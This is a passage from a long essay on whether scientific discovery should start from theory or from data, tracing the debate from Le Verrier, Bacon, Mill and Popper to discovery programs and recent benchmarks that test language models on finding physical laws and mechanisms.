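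The formula contains nothing that anyone could adjust to fit Mercury, whereas Le Verrier could choose his planet's mass and distance to produce the 38 arcseconds. In *Relativity*, Einstein similarly complained that the classical explanations were improbable and invented only to account for Mercury's motion.

*Excerpts from How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (2021) describes a 1913 manuscript in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked out what an earlier version of general relativity implied for Mercury's orbit. That version accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. Einstein therefore knew the number his theory had to match before he had its final version, and philosophers disagree about whether a fact already known supports a theory as strongly as a new one.

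Neptune and Vulcan show why a prediction derived from theory still needs to be tested. Le Verrier predicted both planets from Newton's theory of gravity, using much the same reasoning, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to find out that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

### What a test can show

The hypothetico-deductive method describes the logic of this last step. In the version Earman and Salmon give in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, a scientist deduces an observable result *O* from several premises: the hypothesis *H*, auxiliary hypotheses *A* (for example, that the thermometer is reliable) and initial conditions *I*. If *O* does not occur, at least one premise is false, by *modus tollens* (the valid inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P"). Observing *O* does not prove the premises, because false premises can have true consequences. Descartes,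 for example, derived the correct law of refraction from false premises by comparing light to a tennis ball.

Their example of a successful test is Boyle's law, on which the volume *V* of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its pressure *P*. A gas that fills 1 cubic foot at 1 atmosphere should shrink to half a cubic foot at 2 atmospheres, and it does. But a straight line also passes through these two points. A reading at 3 atmospheres eliminates the line, which would give a volume of zero where the gas actually fills a third of a cubic foot. Infinitely many curves still pass through all three points. One family of them is

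*V* = 1/*P* + *k*(*P* − 1)(*P* − 2)(*P* − 3)

where *k* can be any number. Boyle's law is the case in which *k* is zero. A fourth reading that agrees with the law excludes every other member of this family, but anyone can then write down a new family with an extra factor, (*P* − 4). Most scientists would choose the simplest curve, and Earman and Salmon point out that the method itself gives no reason to prefer it.

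Starting from theory helps most here. The readings alone give no reason to ignore the wilder curves, but deriving 1/*P* from a mechanical account of gases provides one. That reason is only as good as the theory.

The method also has trouble with statistical hypotheses. If vitamin C shortens colds on average, the people who take it in a particular trial will probably recover sooner, but this cannot be strictly deduced. A trial in which they don't recover sooner therefore does not strictly refute the hypothesis.

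### Duhem's problem

Even when a prediction follows strictly from a theory, its failure rarely refutes a single hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation. In the notation above, the failure of *O* shows only that *H*, *A* and *I* are not all true. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, Newton's law might have been false, or the list of planets might have been incomplete. Le Verrier kept the law and proposed another planet. He did the same to explain Mercury's orbit, but in that case the law was wrong.

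Earman and Salmon draw this lesson from the two planets, but they also give an example they consider more straightforward. If light consists of particles that travel in straight lines, a brightly lit ball should cast a uniformly dark shadow. The actual shadow has a bright spot in the center, and they conclude that the particle theory is false if the other premise is true. But the hypothesis contains two claims, that light consists of particles and that the particles travel in straight lines. The bright spot alone therefore doesn't rule out particles, because someone who believed in them could have given up the straight lines. Newton had already suggested that bodies bend the rays passing close to them.

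Duhem left such choices to the good sense of physicists, but evidence can usually guide them, because a changed assumption has consequences that can be tested. A planet beyond Uranus should be visible in a telescope, and astronomers found one. A planet inside Mercury's orbit should be visible during eclipses, but searches failed to find it. That failure didn't settle the question, since someone could always suppose that the bodies near the Sun were too small to see. But each such supposition made the Newtonian explanation harder to test and gave astronomers more reason to consider another theory of gravity.

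### Why the origin of a hypothesis might not matter

Hans Reichenbach, Karl Popper and Carl Hempel, three of the most influential philosophers of science of the twentieth century, would have asked exactly why Le Verrier's prediction, which he had derived from a good theory, deserved more trust than a guess. If Le Verrier had dreamed the figure 325°58′, Galle would still have found the same planet in the same place, and other astronomers could still have checked whether the figure followed from Newton's theory and the positions of Uranus. Whether a statement follows from a theory and whether it agrees with observation are relations between statements, and they hold however anyone came to think of it.

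If this is right, starting from theory has no advantage in itself. A derivation from theory may support a hypothesis, but it supports it just as much when someone first finds the hypothesis in data and derives it years later.

Whewell had already separated the "happy thought", for which he believed there were no rules, from the rest of a discovery. He held that only geniuses had such thoughts, but he didn't consider them wild guesses. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares the fact that prompts a discovery to "the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". After the happy thought came what he called colligation, in which the scientist binds the facts together under a general idea and sharpens both the idea and the facts. Whewell thought a proper colligation already gave some support to the result, so he was less strict about what counts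 as support than the philosophers who later adopted his view of inspiration.

Reichenbach wanted philosophers to reconstruct scientific reasoning so they could assess its logic, and to leave the study of how discoveries actually happen to psychologists and sociologists. He noticed that discoverers often reason inductively, but considered this merely a fact about their psychology. Popper held that how a new idea occurs to someone, whether it is a theory or a musical theme, "is irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". In his view, the logician asks whether a statement can be tested and whether it contradicts other statements. Popper also denied that passing a test makes a theory probable, so strictly speaking he was concerned with how well a theory had survived its tests rather than how much support it had.

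Scientists usually state theories in terms that never appear in a description of the data, such as "atom" or "gravitational field", and Hempel argued in 1966 that no mechanical routine could supply such terms. The standard example of a good idea reached without a method is August Kekulé's ring structure for benzene, which came to him in a dream. According to the Stanford entry, Hempel argued in *Thoughts on the Limitations of Discovery by Computer* (1985) that a computer cannot devise new concepts, because it can use only those available in the language it has been given.

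These arguments support three different conclusions. The first is that no method of discovery exists, the second is that philosophers should not study discovery, and the third is that the origin of a hypothesis has no bearing on its support. A critic can refute either of the first two without weakening the third.

### Simon and Laudan

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, answered Popper in 1973 by treating discovery as a search. There are far too many sequences of chess moves to examine them all, so good players use rules of thumb to decide which to consider. Scientists choose hypotheses in a similar way. A rule of thumb, or *heuristic*, does not guarantee a solution, but it can lead to one in far fewer steps than blind trial and error. One set of heuristics can be better than another, and Simon thought this was enough for a logic of discovery.

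Le Verrier's work on Uranus fits this description well. He ruled out planets inside the orbit of Uranus, restricted the search to one plane, and started from the Titius–Bode distance. This last assumption was bad, but it kept the problem manageable. Simon's account also explains why a logic of discovery would not let anyone become a great scientist by following the rules, a worry that *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* (Alai, 2004) describes. Heuristics can fail, and someone has to know which ones suit the problem.

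Simon thus had a good answer to Popper's claim that logic has no place in the invention of theories. A later paper by Simon and colleagues, *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, added that discovery consists of many activities, including designing experiments, building instruments and finding regularities, and that most of them look nothing like a flash of inspiration. But these arguments are about how scientists find hypotheses, and they don't address the claim about support. Even if an efficient search finds a hypothesis sooner, someone still has to test it.

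Laudan argued in his 1980 essay that philosophers lost their main reason to look for a logic of discovery when consequentialist methods, which justify a theory by testing its consequences, replaced generative methods, which justify it by how it was derived. He accepted that rules for discovery might exist, but he thought they weren't needed for justification, because testing could support a theory better than its derivation could. He mainly defended this claim about support, and he challenged anyone who still wanted a logic of discovery to say what it was for.

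One possible answer lies in what Laudan called *pursuit*, a stage between discovery and justification when scientists decide which hypotheses deserve their time. A hypothesis's origin clearly matters at this stage. George Airy, the head of the Greenwich observatory, pressed for a search at Cambridge in the summer of 1846 because he had seen that Le Verrier's prediction was close to one from Adams. He would hardly have pressed for a search if the prediction had come from a dream. The Cambridge astronomers recorded Neptune that August and failed to recognize it, but Airy's reason for looking was sound.

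### Jantzen's miracle argument

Jantzen (2016), in *Discovery without a 'logic' would be a miracle*, offers a more ambitious reply, which concerns hypotheses with new variables. Hempel thought no routine could produce these. Jantzen defines a logic of discovery as a computable procedure that takes in data and existing theories and puts out hypotheses that are likely to hold for new data. For example, Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, to explain why electrons from radioactive decay had varying energies. He could have proposed two particles, three particles, a new field, or any of infinitely many other things.

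Suppose that a hypothesis predicts one number, and that any value within a certain interval is close enough. The interval is finite and the range of possible values is infinite, so the proportion of values that are acceptable is zero. A random guess would have no realistic chance of success, yet scientists succeed after rather few attempts, so they cannot be guessing at random. If they narrow the possibilities by looking for simplicity or for agreement with known theory, those constraints must themselves be well chosen, or success would again be extremely unlikely. Jantzen concludes that the choices follow a general method, which a computer could carry out unless humans can compute things that computers cannot.

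The probability of zero depends on treating equal intervals on an infinite line as equally likely, and no probability distribution can do that. Le Verrier was looking for a planet's longitude, which lies between 0 and 360 degrees, so a random guess had a 1 in 180 chance of landing within a degree of the truth. Jantzen could fairly reply that somebody first had to reduce the puzzle of Uranus to a question about one planet's longitude. Astronomers had considered only about half a dozen explanations, and one of them was right. But they had narrowed the field mostly by using Newton's theory, which suggests that scientists succeed by building on tested theories. It is much less clear that all the sciences also share one method. If learning from past theories is enough to count as a logic of discovery, few opponents of such a logic ever denied that it exists.

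Jantzen also cites programs as evidence against Hempel's claim that a computer must stay within the variables it was given. Some algorithms add unobserved variables to a statistical model when the observed ones are correlated in ways that the model cannot explain. One of Simon's BACON programs postulated a property of wires that we would call conductance. Alai objects that the program identified this property only by its effect on the current, which is like explaining why opium makes people sleep by citing its "sleep-inducing power". The objection shows that the program had no theory of conductance, but the program still introduced a variable it was not given.

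Only Jantzen's point about the reliability of methods challenges the claim about support. If a procedure has usually produced hypotheses that survived testing, that is a reason to take a new hypothesis from it seriously, even before anyone tests it. Popper's sharp separation doesn't allow for this. A defender can answer that the procedure earned its reputation through tests of its earlier results, and that this reputation matters less as tests of the new hypothesis come in. Both points seem correct. Origin can be evidence for someone who has little else to go on. In 1859, for example, astronomers' best reason to expect a planet inside Mercury's orbit was that Le Verrier had been right about Neptune.

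## The case for starting from data, and how much theory it needs

Le Verrier could predict the position of an unseen planet because he had Newton's law of gravitation. Newton had argued for that law from regularities in the motions of planets and moons. Johannes Kepler had found the most important of these regularities in observations, largely Tycho Brahe's, before anyone could derive them from a theory. So even the best example of theory-first work rests on earlier work that began with data.

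Defenders of starting from data also worry that a theory can mislead people about where to look, as Newton's misled Le Verrier about Vulcan. But somebody still has to decide which quantities to measure. It is harder to say how much theory such decisions involve, and whether that theory does any harm.

### Bacon's tables

Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, published his method in the *Novum Organum* in 1620. He complained that philosophers jumped from a few casual observations to sweeping axioms and deduced everything else from them. He wanted investigators to work gradually from many facts to modest generalizations, and only then to broader ones. His main worked example is an inquiry into the nature of heat, for which he drew up three tables.

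The table of presence lists cases of heat, such as sunlight, flames, lightning, boiling liquids, damp hay and the bodies of animals. The table of absence lists cases that resemble these as closely as possible but lack heat. For example, Bacon paired moonlight with sunlight because nobody had felt any warmth from the Moon. The table of degrees lists cases in which heat increases or decreases, such as animals becoming hotter with exercise and an anvil becoming hot under the hammer.

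Bacon reasoned that the underlying nature of heat must be present wherever there is heat, absent wherever there is none, and greater where there is more. He therefore ruled out light, because boiling water is hot without shining and the Moon shines without warming anything. He also ruled out a substance that flows from one body to another, because red-hot iron warms other things without losing weight. Motion remained, and he concluded that heat is an expanding motion, held in check, that acts on the small particles of a body. He called this provisional interpretation his "first vintage" and listed 27 kinds of especially revealing cases that could help refine such results.

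It was a good guess. Physicists now explain heat by the random motion of molecules, whereas many eighteenth-century chemists, who had much better data than Bacon, thought heat was a weightless fluid. The weakness of Bacon's method was that his eliminations, like Descartes', required a complete list of candidates. Red-hot iron, for example, is evidence against a heavy substance but not against a weightless one. Bacon admitted that his exclusions could not be complete until people had sounder notions of the simple natures on the list. He also didn't want people to collect facts without thinking. He compared mere collectors to ants and pure reasoners to spiders, and preferred the bee, which gathers material and digests it.

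### Newton's deductions and Mill's methods

Newton wanted something stronger than elimination. In the *Principia* (1687), he derived the law of gravitation from regularities that he called phenomena. A simplified version of his argument treats the orbits as circles. A planet that moves steadily around a circle of radius *r* in time *T* accelerates toward the center at the rate

*a* = 4π²*r* / *T*²

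By Kepler's third law, *T*² = *kr*³, where *k* is the same for every planet. Substituting this gives

*a* = 4π² / (*kr*²)

so the acceleration falls off as the square of the distance. Newton then turned to the Moon, which is about 60 Earth radii away and accelerates toward the Earth at about 0.0027 meters per second squared. A stone near the ground accelerates at 9.8, about 3,600 times as much, and 3,600 is 60 squared. Newton concluded that the same force acts on both, and he extended it by induction to all bodies.

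The argument contains no guess about what causes gravity, and Newton refused to offer one. But it needs his laws of motion, which connect acceleration with force, so he deduced the inverse-square law from the phenomena together with a theory. Duhem pointed out that if every body attracts every other, the planets pull one another slightly off course, so Kepler's laws are not exactly true. Newton's conclusion therefore contradicts his premises, which cannot happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. The best defense is that he needed Kepler's laws only as close approximations. The small departures from them then became evidence too, because the theory predicts how large they should be.

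John Stuart Mill turned the idea behind Bacon's tables into general rules in *A System of Logic* (1843). Suppose several guests fall ill after a dinner. If the sick guests have nothing in common except that they ate the oysters, the oysters probably made them ill (the method of agreement). The case is stronger if two guests ate the same meal except that one also had oysters, and only the guest who had oysters fell ill (the method of difference). Mill's joint method combines these two. An investigator can also check whether guests who ate more oysters became sicker (the method of concomitant variations). Finally, an investigator can subtract the effects of known causes and look for the cause of what remains (the method of residues), as Le Verrier did when he subtracted the pull of the known planets from the motion of Uranus.

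Whewell objected that these rules take for granted the hardest part of the work, reducing a messy situation to a list of factors. If the cook opened the oysters with a dirty knife and nobody thought to list the knife, Mill's methods will wrongly identify the oysters as the cause.

Mill and Whewell also disagreed about Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. Whewell thought Kepler had added the idea of an ellipse to Tycho's observations. Mill thought the ellipse was in the facts and Kepler had only described it, like a sailor who follows a coast until he is back where he started and reports an island. Mill was right that the orbit had its shape before anyone thought about it, but finding that shape was harder than his comparison suggests, since Kepler tried an egg-shaped orbit before he settled on the ellipse.

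### How a program found Kepler's third law

Simon's view that discovery is a search guided by rules of thumb led to a series of programs named after Bacon. Pat Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow described them in *Scientific Discovery* (1987). The simplest version of BACON relies mainly on three rules:

- If a term has the same value in every case, propose that it is constant.
- If two terms increase together, calculate their ratio.
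- If one term increases as another decreases, calculate their product.

The table applies these rules to the planets Kepler knew. *D* is a planet's average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and *P* is its period in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 1.608 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 0.6152 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
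| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

Distance (*D*) and period (*P*) increase together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That term rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two to get *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet to within about 0.1 percent. Kepler published this law in 1619, after years of attempts.

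BACON has no concept of gravity, force or even a planet, so this is a success for the data-first side. But Langley and his colleagues had done some of the work in advance. They gave the program only two columns, though a table of planets might also list brightness, color and number of moons. The distances also depended on theory. Nobody could measure the distance from Mars to the Sun directly, so astronomers calculated it from angles, assuming that the planets go around the Sun. Someone also had to decide how much a "constant" term could vary. In old measurements of Jupiter's moons, *D*³/*P*² varies from about 51 to 58, so the program finds the law only if it is set to ignore differences of that size.

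Later versions handled more variables by varying one quantity at a time and holding the others fixed, much as Mill recommended. They recovered the law that relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. People still chose the quantities and the operations for combining them. These choices amount to a theory, but a thin one. The assumption that a law combines a few quantities by multiplication and division isn't specific to planets, and it worked just as well for gases.

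### The end of theory

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, made a much more extreme claim in *The End of Theory* (2008). He argued that scientists with enough data could stop looking for models. They could feed measurements into very large computers and let statistical algorithms find patterns, without a hypothesis about what the patterns might be. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. His main example was Google, which matched advertisements to web pages and translated languages without a theory of either.

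Google also provided a well-known counterexample, its Flu Trends service, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches. According to David Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), the developers had picked their search terms from 50 million candidates by matching them to only 1,152 data points. They had to weed out terms about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. In early 2013, the service estimated more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the US health authorities did. Someone who knows why people search for flu symptoms can anticipate when the correlation might fail, for example when alarming news makes healthy people search too, instead of finding out only after it has failed.

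Anderson was right that a correlation can be useful long before anyone explains it. But advertising suits his argument unusually well, because new clicks arrive every second to show when a correlation has stopped working, and little money is lost in the meantime. A scientist who wants to know what happens where nobody has measured has no new data to reveal the error.

### Whether observation already contains theory

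Hanson gave the classic argument against neutral data in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined Kepler and Tycho watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believed that the Sun circles the Earth, sees the Sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a stationary Sun. Hanson concluded that observation is "theory-laden", meaning that people's beliefs shape what they see. Popper made a simpler point when he told a lecture audience to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, and they wanted to know what they should observe.

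Popper's demonstration refutes the view that people can collect data with no idea of what matters. Hanson's example supports less than he thought, because Kepler and Tycho could have agreed on the angle between the Sun and the horizon at a given minute even while disagreeing about what was moving. Kepler used Tycho's measurements to work out orbits around the Sun, though Tycho never accepted that the Earth moves. The theory behind a set of data does the most damage when the data are used to test that same theory. Distances calculated from a Sun-centered model could not fairly test whether the planets go around the Sun, but they could still show how distance relates to period.

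### Many formulas for the same points

Even when everyone agrees on the data, they have to choose a formula. Most of the infinitely many curves that fit the readings for Boyle's law are too strange to tempt anyone. The more realistic danger is a perfectly ordinary formula that works only over the range someone has measured. Suppose Kepler had known only Venus, Earth and Mars. His law amounts to *P* = *D*^1.5 in these units. The quadratic formula

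*P* = 0.375*D*² + 0.75*D* − 0.125

also gives the periods of all three planets to within half a percent. With slightly rough measurements, nobody could have told the two formulas apart. But the quadratic gives Jupiter a period of 13.9 years instead of 11.9, and Saturn one of 41.1 years instead of 29.5.

Someone who starts from data can reply that more varied data would solve the problem, and here adding Jupiter would have been enough. They can also prefer formulas with fewer arbitrary numbers, as Peirce did. The quadratic has three, while Kepler's law has only its exponent. These are good replies, but they don't always work. The Titius–Bode rule was fairly simple too, and it fitted newly discovered bodies before it failed for Neptune, where Kepler's law holds. An astronomer in 1840 with only a table of planets would have had trouble explaining why Kepler's law deserved more trust than the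 Titius–Bode rule.

AI systems run into the same problem. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the formula that best fit a set of nuclear measurements included a resonance that the data do not contain.

### Chance patterns in large datasets

Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo answered Anderson in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017), partly by using Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. For example, every string of nine zeros and ones contains three equal digits that are evenly spaced, while the eight-digit string 00110011 does not. Calude and Longo argued that every sufficiently large database must also contain correlations, whatever its numbers refer to, and that most of these are spurious, so having too much information tends to be like having very little.

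The theorems are correct, but the database sizes they require grow so fast that the theorems have little bearing on most actual databases. Ordinary chance is a more pressing problem. A table with 1,000 unrelated variables has 499,500 pairs, so if a correlation of a certain strength appears by chance in one pair out of a thousand, the table will contain about 500 such correlations.

Advocates of starting from data reply that each correlation should be checked on new data, where most of the false ones will disappear. This is sound advice if new data are available and people keep count of how many patterns they have tried. But Anderson's argument still fails, because someone has to decide which of the surviving correlations to test again, and an idea of what could cause what makes that decision much easier.

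### Choosing experiments at random

The quadratic formula for the planets looked good because the measurements covered too little. Theory might help scientists choose more revealing measurements, or it might keep them measuring in the region they already understand. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated a community of scientists to test which happens. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2022, and the journal *Collective Intelligence* published it in February 2026.

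The simulated world consists of clusters of points in a space with 20 or 100 dimensions. Each dimension stands for something measurable. If the scientists were studying an alien species, for instance, the dimensions might be height, weight and score on a memory test. An agent runs an experiment by fixing the value of one dimension and recording the others. Its "theory" is a small neural network that compresses an observation into three or six numbers and tries to reconstruct the observation from them. The agents also share observations or theories.

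Dubova and her colleagues compared random choice with six other strategies, two of them hybrids. Agents using these six strategies began with ten random observations and then chose at random a tenth of the time. The table shows how much larger or smaller their average error was than that of agents who always chose at random, over about 9,000 simulations.

| Where the agent looked next | Error on the data it had collected | Error on the whole simulated world |
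|---|---|---|
| Near an observation its theory explained well (confirmation) | −433 | +1,228 |
| Near an observation on which another agent's theory disagreed (disagreement) | −405 | +667 |
| Near an observation its theory explained badly (falsification) | −276 | +657 |
| Far from all its earlier observations (novelty) | +158 | +262 |

Agents who tried to confirm their theories ended up with the worst theories but rated them the most highly, because they had collected similar observations, which are easier to explain. Agents who looked for novelty collected observations that were varied but untypical of the world. Agents who chose at random got a sample that was both varied and representative. The agents had no way of noticing that they were misjudging their theories, since among groups with the same strategy, those whose theories fitted their own data better usually also explained the whole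 world better.

Dubova and colleagues also gave agents a head start by training their theories on up to 100 random observations, and the ranking did not change. They concluded that scientists should let theory influence their choice of experiments less than philosophers have often supposed. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) reports a more cautious view from Dubova, who thinks it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

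That caution seems right, because the simulation gives theory little chance to be useful. An agent trying to falsify its theory looks near an observation that the theory already explains badly. Popper had in mind bolder predictions about cases nobody has examined, such as that a planet will be found at a particular place in the sky. The simulated theories could hardly make such predictions, because a cluster of points has no underlying law that extends beyond it. A hundred random observations are also a poor substitute for Newtonian mechanics. Dubova and her colleagues point out that they fixed the dimensions in advance, so their results don't count against using theory to decide what to measure. But the results do show that people who choose experiments with a weak theory can become steadily more confident while learning less.

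In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023), Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, tested the same claim in a setting closer to real research. They replaced the clusters with four established models of human thought, which cover sorting objects into categories, choosing between gambles, switching between tasks, and naming the ink color of a word that may spell a different color (the Stroop task). The simulated scientist tried to recover each model with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting choices. It began with ten experimental conditions and added ten more in each of 50 rounds. The team ran this 20 times for each combination of model and sampling strategy.

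Choosing the conditions on which two regression models' predictions differed most was worse than random choice in all four cases. Compared with random choice, falsification reduced the error by about 2 percent for the gambles but increased it by 4 to 25 percent in the other three cases. Novelty made no clear difference in any case. Choosing the conditions for which the regression's predictions were least certain did as well as random choice in three cases and worse in one.

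Much like the earlier study, Musslick and colleagues attribute the advantage of random choice to the wider range of results it collects. Their numbers only partly support this. The least-confident strategy collected far less varied results than random choice on all four tasks, yet usually did just as well. They also report a correlation of 0.51 between the variance of the results and the final error, but this means that more varied results went with larger errors. The four tasks differ greatly in both quantities, so pooling them may have hidden the real relationship.

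The follow-up makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of artificial clusters, and it shows that the best strategy depends on the subject. But it shares an important limitation with the original, because its simulated scientist could adjust the numbers in its regression but never replace it with a different kind of theory. Using a theory to choose evidence is especially risky when the theory cannot be right.

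### Finding laws in altered worlds

Language models are a better test in that they can propose a different kind of theory. But they have been trained on textbooks, so a model that produces Kepler's law from a table of planets may be recalling it. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by changing the laws. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics. In one simulated world, gravity might weaken with the 1.5th power of distance instead of the square. The model chooses two masses and a distance, receives the force, repeats this as often as the rules allow, and submits a formula. Doubling the distance in that world would reduce the force to 35 percent of its original value instead of 25, so a few good measurements would expose the change.

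*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports new NewtonBench scores for three of the smaller language models. The team added EpiCompass, software that records each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. The best combination, EpiCompass with Muse-Glimmer-30B, found the right form of the law in 72.1 percent of tasks, compared with 66.5 percent for the same model in a plain loop of reasoning and experiment. The table breaks down the higher score.

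| What the model could experiment on | Easy law | Medium law | Hard law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law by itself | 94.4% | 90.3% | 70.8% |
| A simple system containing the law | 97.2% | 83.3% | 51.4% |
| A complex system containing the law | 83.3% | 61.1% | 16.7% |

These models were clearly doing more than reciting textbooks. They had more trouble when they could observe a law's effects only through the behavior of a larger system, which is how scientists usually observe them, although stronger models might do better. Many of the errors were basic. Yu and colleagues found that in 25 percent of runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the plain loop, the model made claims that its own measurements did not support. In 16 percent, it kept a hypothesis after recognizing evidence against it.

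A high score on NewtonBench does not show that a model can do without theory. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), the benchmark's altered laws are dimensionally consistent variations on famous equations. A model that knows the ordinary law of gravity therefore starts with the right variables and a formula it only needs to modify.

NewtonBench also provides evidence that a model can predict results accurately without discovering the law behind them. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) tested an older model, GPT-4.1, on tasks of medium difficulty. When the model could also run its own analysis code, two-thirds of its formulas predicted the results closely over the whole test range, but only 43 percent had the right form.

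*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) made the repair much harder. Its 22 worlds include features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. The model places test particles, receives noisy records of their motion, and submits both a formula and an explanation in words. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10 percent and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 11 models tested in May 2026, passed 26 percent of worlds on a single attempt and half when given five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds. Some failures came from too narrow a set of measurements. One model, for example, missed a force that varied over time because it had measured at too few moments.

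Wiemann and colleagues compared experiments chosen by the models with experiments chosen at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they chose themselves, while the open-source models did about equally well either way. The older models that Mandve and Fernando tested look similar to the open-source ones. Over 96 tasks of medium difficulty for each method, random measurements led to 37 correct laws, and two methods that took measurements where the candidate formulas disagreed led to 36 and 35.

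So a scientist with weak theories will find it hard to choose experiments better than random choice would, but a better scientist can. This fits the simulations well enough, since their agents were very limited. It also suggests that how much theory a scientist should use in choosing experiments depends on how good the theory is and how readily the scientist will give it up.

In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes. They changed one physical law in 14 of the 15 rooms, but did not tell the models about the change or that there was a law to find. GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 percent of its runs. The other 11 models never did both. When the researchers asked GPT-6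 Astra to find a law and gave it a clue about the room, its score rose to 28.6 percent.

In one room, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing anything pauses the force for a while. GPT-6 Astra noticed the red ball start moving again when it should have stayed still, dropped its planned collision test, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart and carried on with its plan. Both had the restart in their data, but it is surprising only to someone who expects a resting ball to stay at rest, and that expectation comes from a theory of motion.

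### From patterns to mechanisms

A correct law may not explain what produces the pattern it describes. A chemist may find the curve that a reaction follows as it slows down without knowing that molecules are gradually blocking the catalyst's surface. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechHypoBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can identify what produces a pattern.

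They began with mechanisms that scientists had proposed in 244 papers from 14 fields, and turned each into a small simulation. They then ran the simulations under experimental conditions taken from unrelated real datasets, and added some noise. This gave them data with realistic gaps and groupings but a known cause. They also replaced telltale names so that a model could not simply recognize the paper. The AI system analyzes part of the data and writes its hypothesis in ordinary language. A separate language model is given only that hypothesis and predicts from it whether a result will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The score is the share of correct predictions.

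| Hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best AI system (GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Hypothesis from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The hard tasks are the ones where simple trends mislead. Someone who looked at each factor separately, as in a crude version of Mill's concomitant variations, would get at least six of ten comparisons wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but several other systems scored around 30 percent on these tasks, lower than a hypothesis borrowed from a different task did. The scores understate what some of the systems could do, because Xie and colleagues treated a missing or invalid answer as no hypothesis. The general-purpose systems gave valid answers to 214 to 289 of the 300 tasks.

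In a further test on 40 tasks, Xie and colleagues gave two of the systems a summary of how the results varied with the conditions. The systems could have worked out everything in the summary from the data, yet it raised both scores by 10 percentage points, so they had missed patterns in the data. Their written explanations still fell short of the true mechanism, which suggests that finding the patterns was only part of their difficulty. They also had to think of a process that would produce the patterns, and the data did not provide candidates.

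## The case for taking hypotheses from data and testing them against theory

An astronomer who had data on only Venus, Earth and Mars could not have told Kepler's law apart from a quadratic formula that also fits those planets. Newton's laws would have let the astronomer choose between them without measuring Jupiter, because they imply that a planet's period grows as its distance to the power of 1.5.

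Cornelio and colleagues, the IBM Research team behind AI-Descartes, built a general method on this idea. Researchers often choose among formulas that fit about equally well by balancing accuracy and simplicity. The team objects that many formulas are both accurate and simple, and that some of these contradict established physics. They argue that deduction from the background theory can identify the formula that will also hold where nobody has measured, so a few data points may be enough to discover a law.

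### How AI-Descartes works

The user gives the program four inputs:

- the background theory, written as axioms
- the class of formulas to consider, set by a list of operators and by constraints, such as that the result must never decrease
- the data
- numerical preferences, such as the largest acceptable error

The axioms can include quantities that nobody has measured. In the test on Kepler's law, for example, the data contain only masses, distances and periods, but the axioms also refer to forces. According to the team, earlier programs that combined regression with prior knowledge could only restrict the formula itself, for instance by requiring positive values.

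The regression step builds each formula as a tree. In √(*d*³/(*m*₁ + *m*₂)), the square root is at the top, the division is below it, and the variables are at the ends of the branches. For each tree shape, an optimization solver looks for the powers and constants that minimize the sum of the squared errors. With the operators +, −, ×, ÷ and √, there are 60 shapes at a maximum depth of three, 4,485 at four and more than ten million at five. The team stopped at three. A branch can end in a product of powers, such as *m*₁*d*², so even these shallow trees cover fairly complicated formulas.

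The candidates then go to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that handles arithmetic as well as logic. It may prove that a candidate follows from the axioms, find a counterexample (a set of values that satisfies every axiom but not the formula), or run out of time. If it proves a candidate, the program returns that formula as the answer. Otherwise the program ranks the candidates by their distance from the theory, and the user has to collect more data or add constraints.

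### Distance from the data and from the theory

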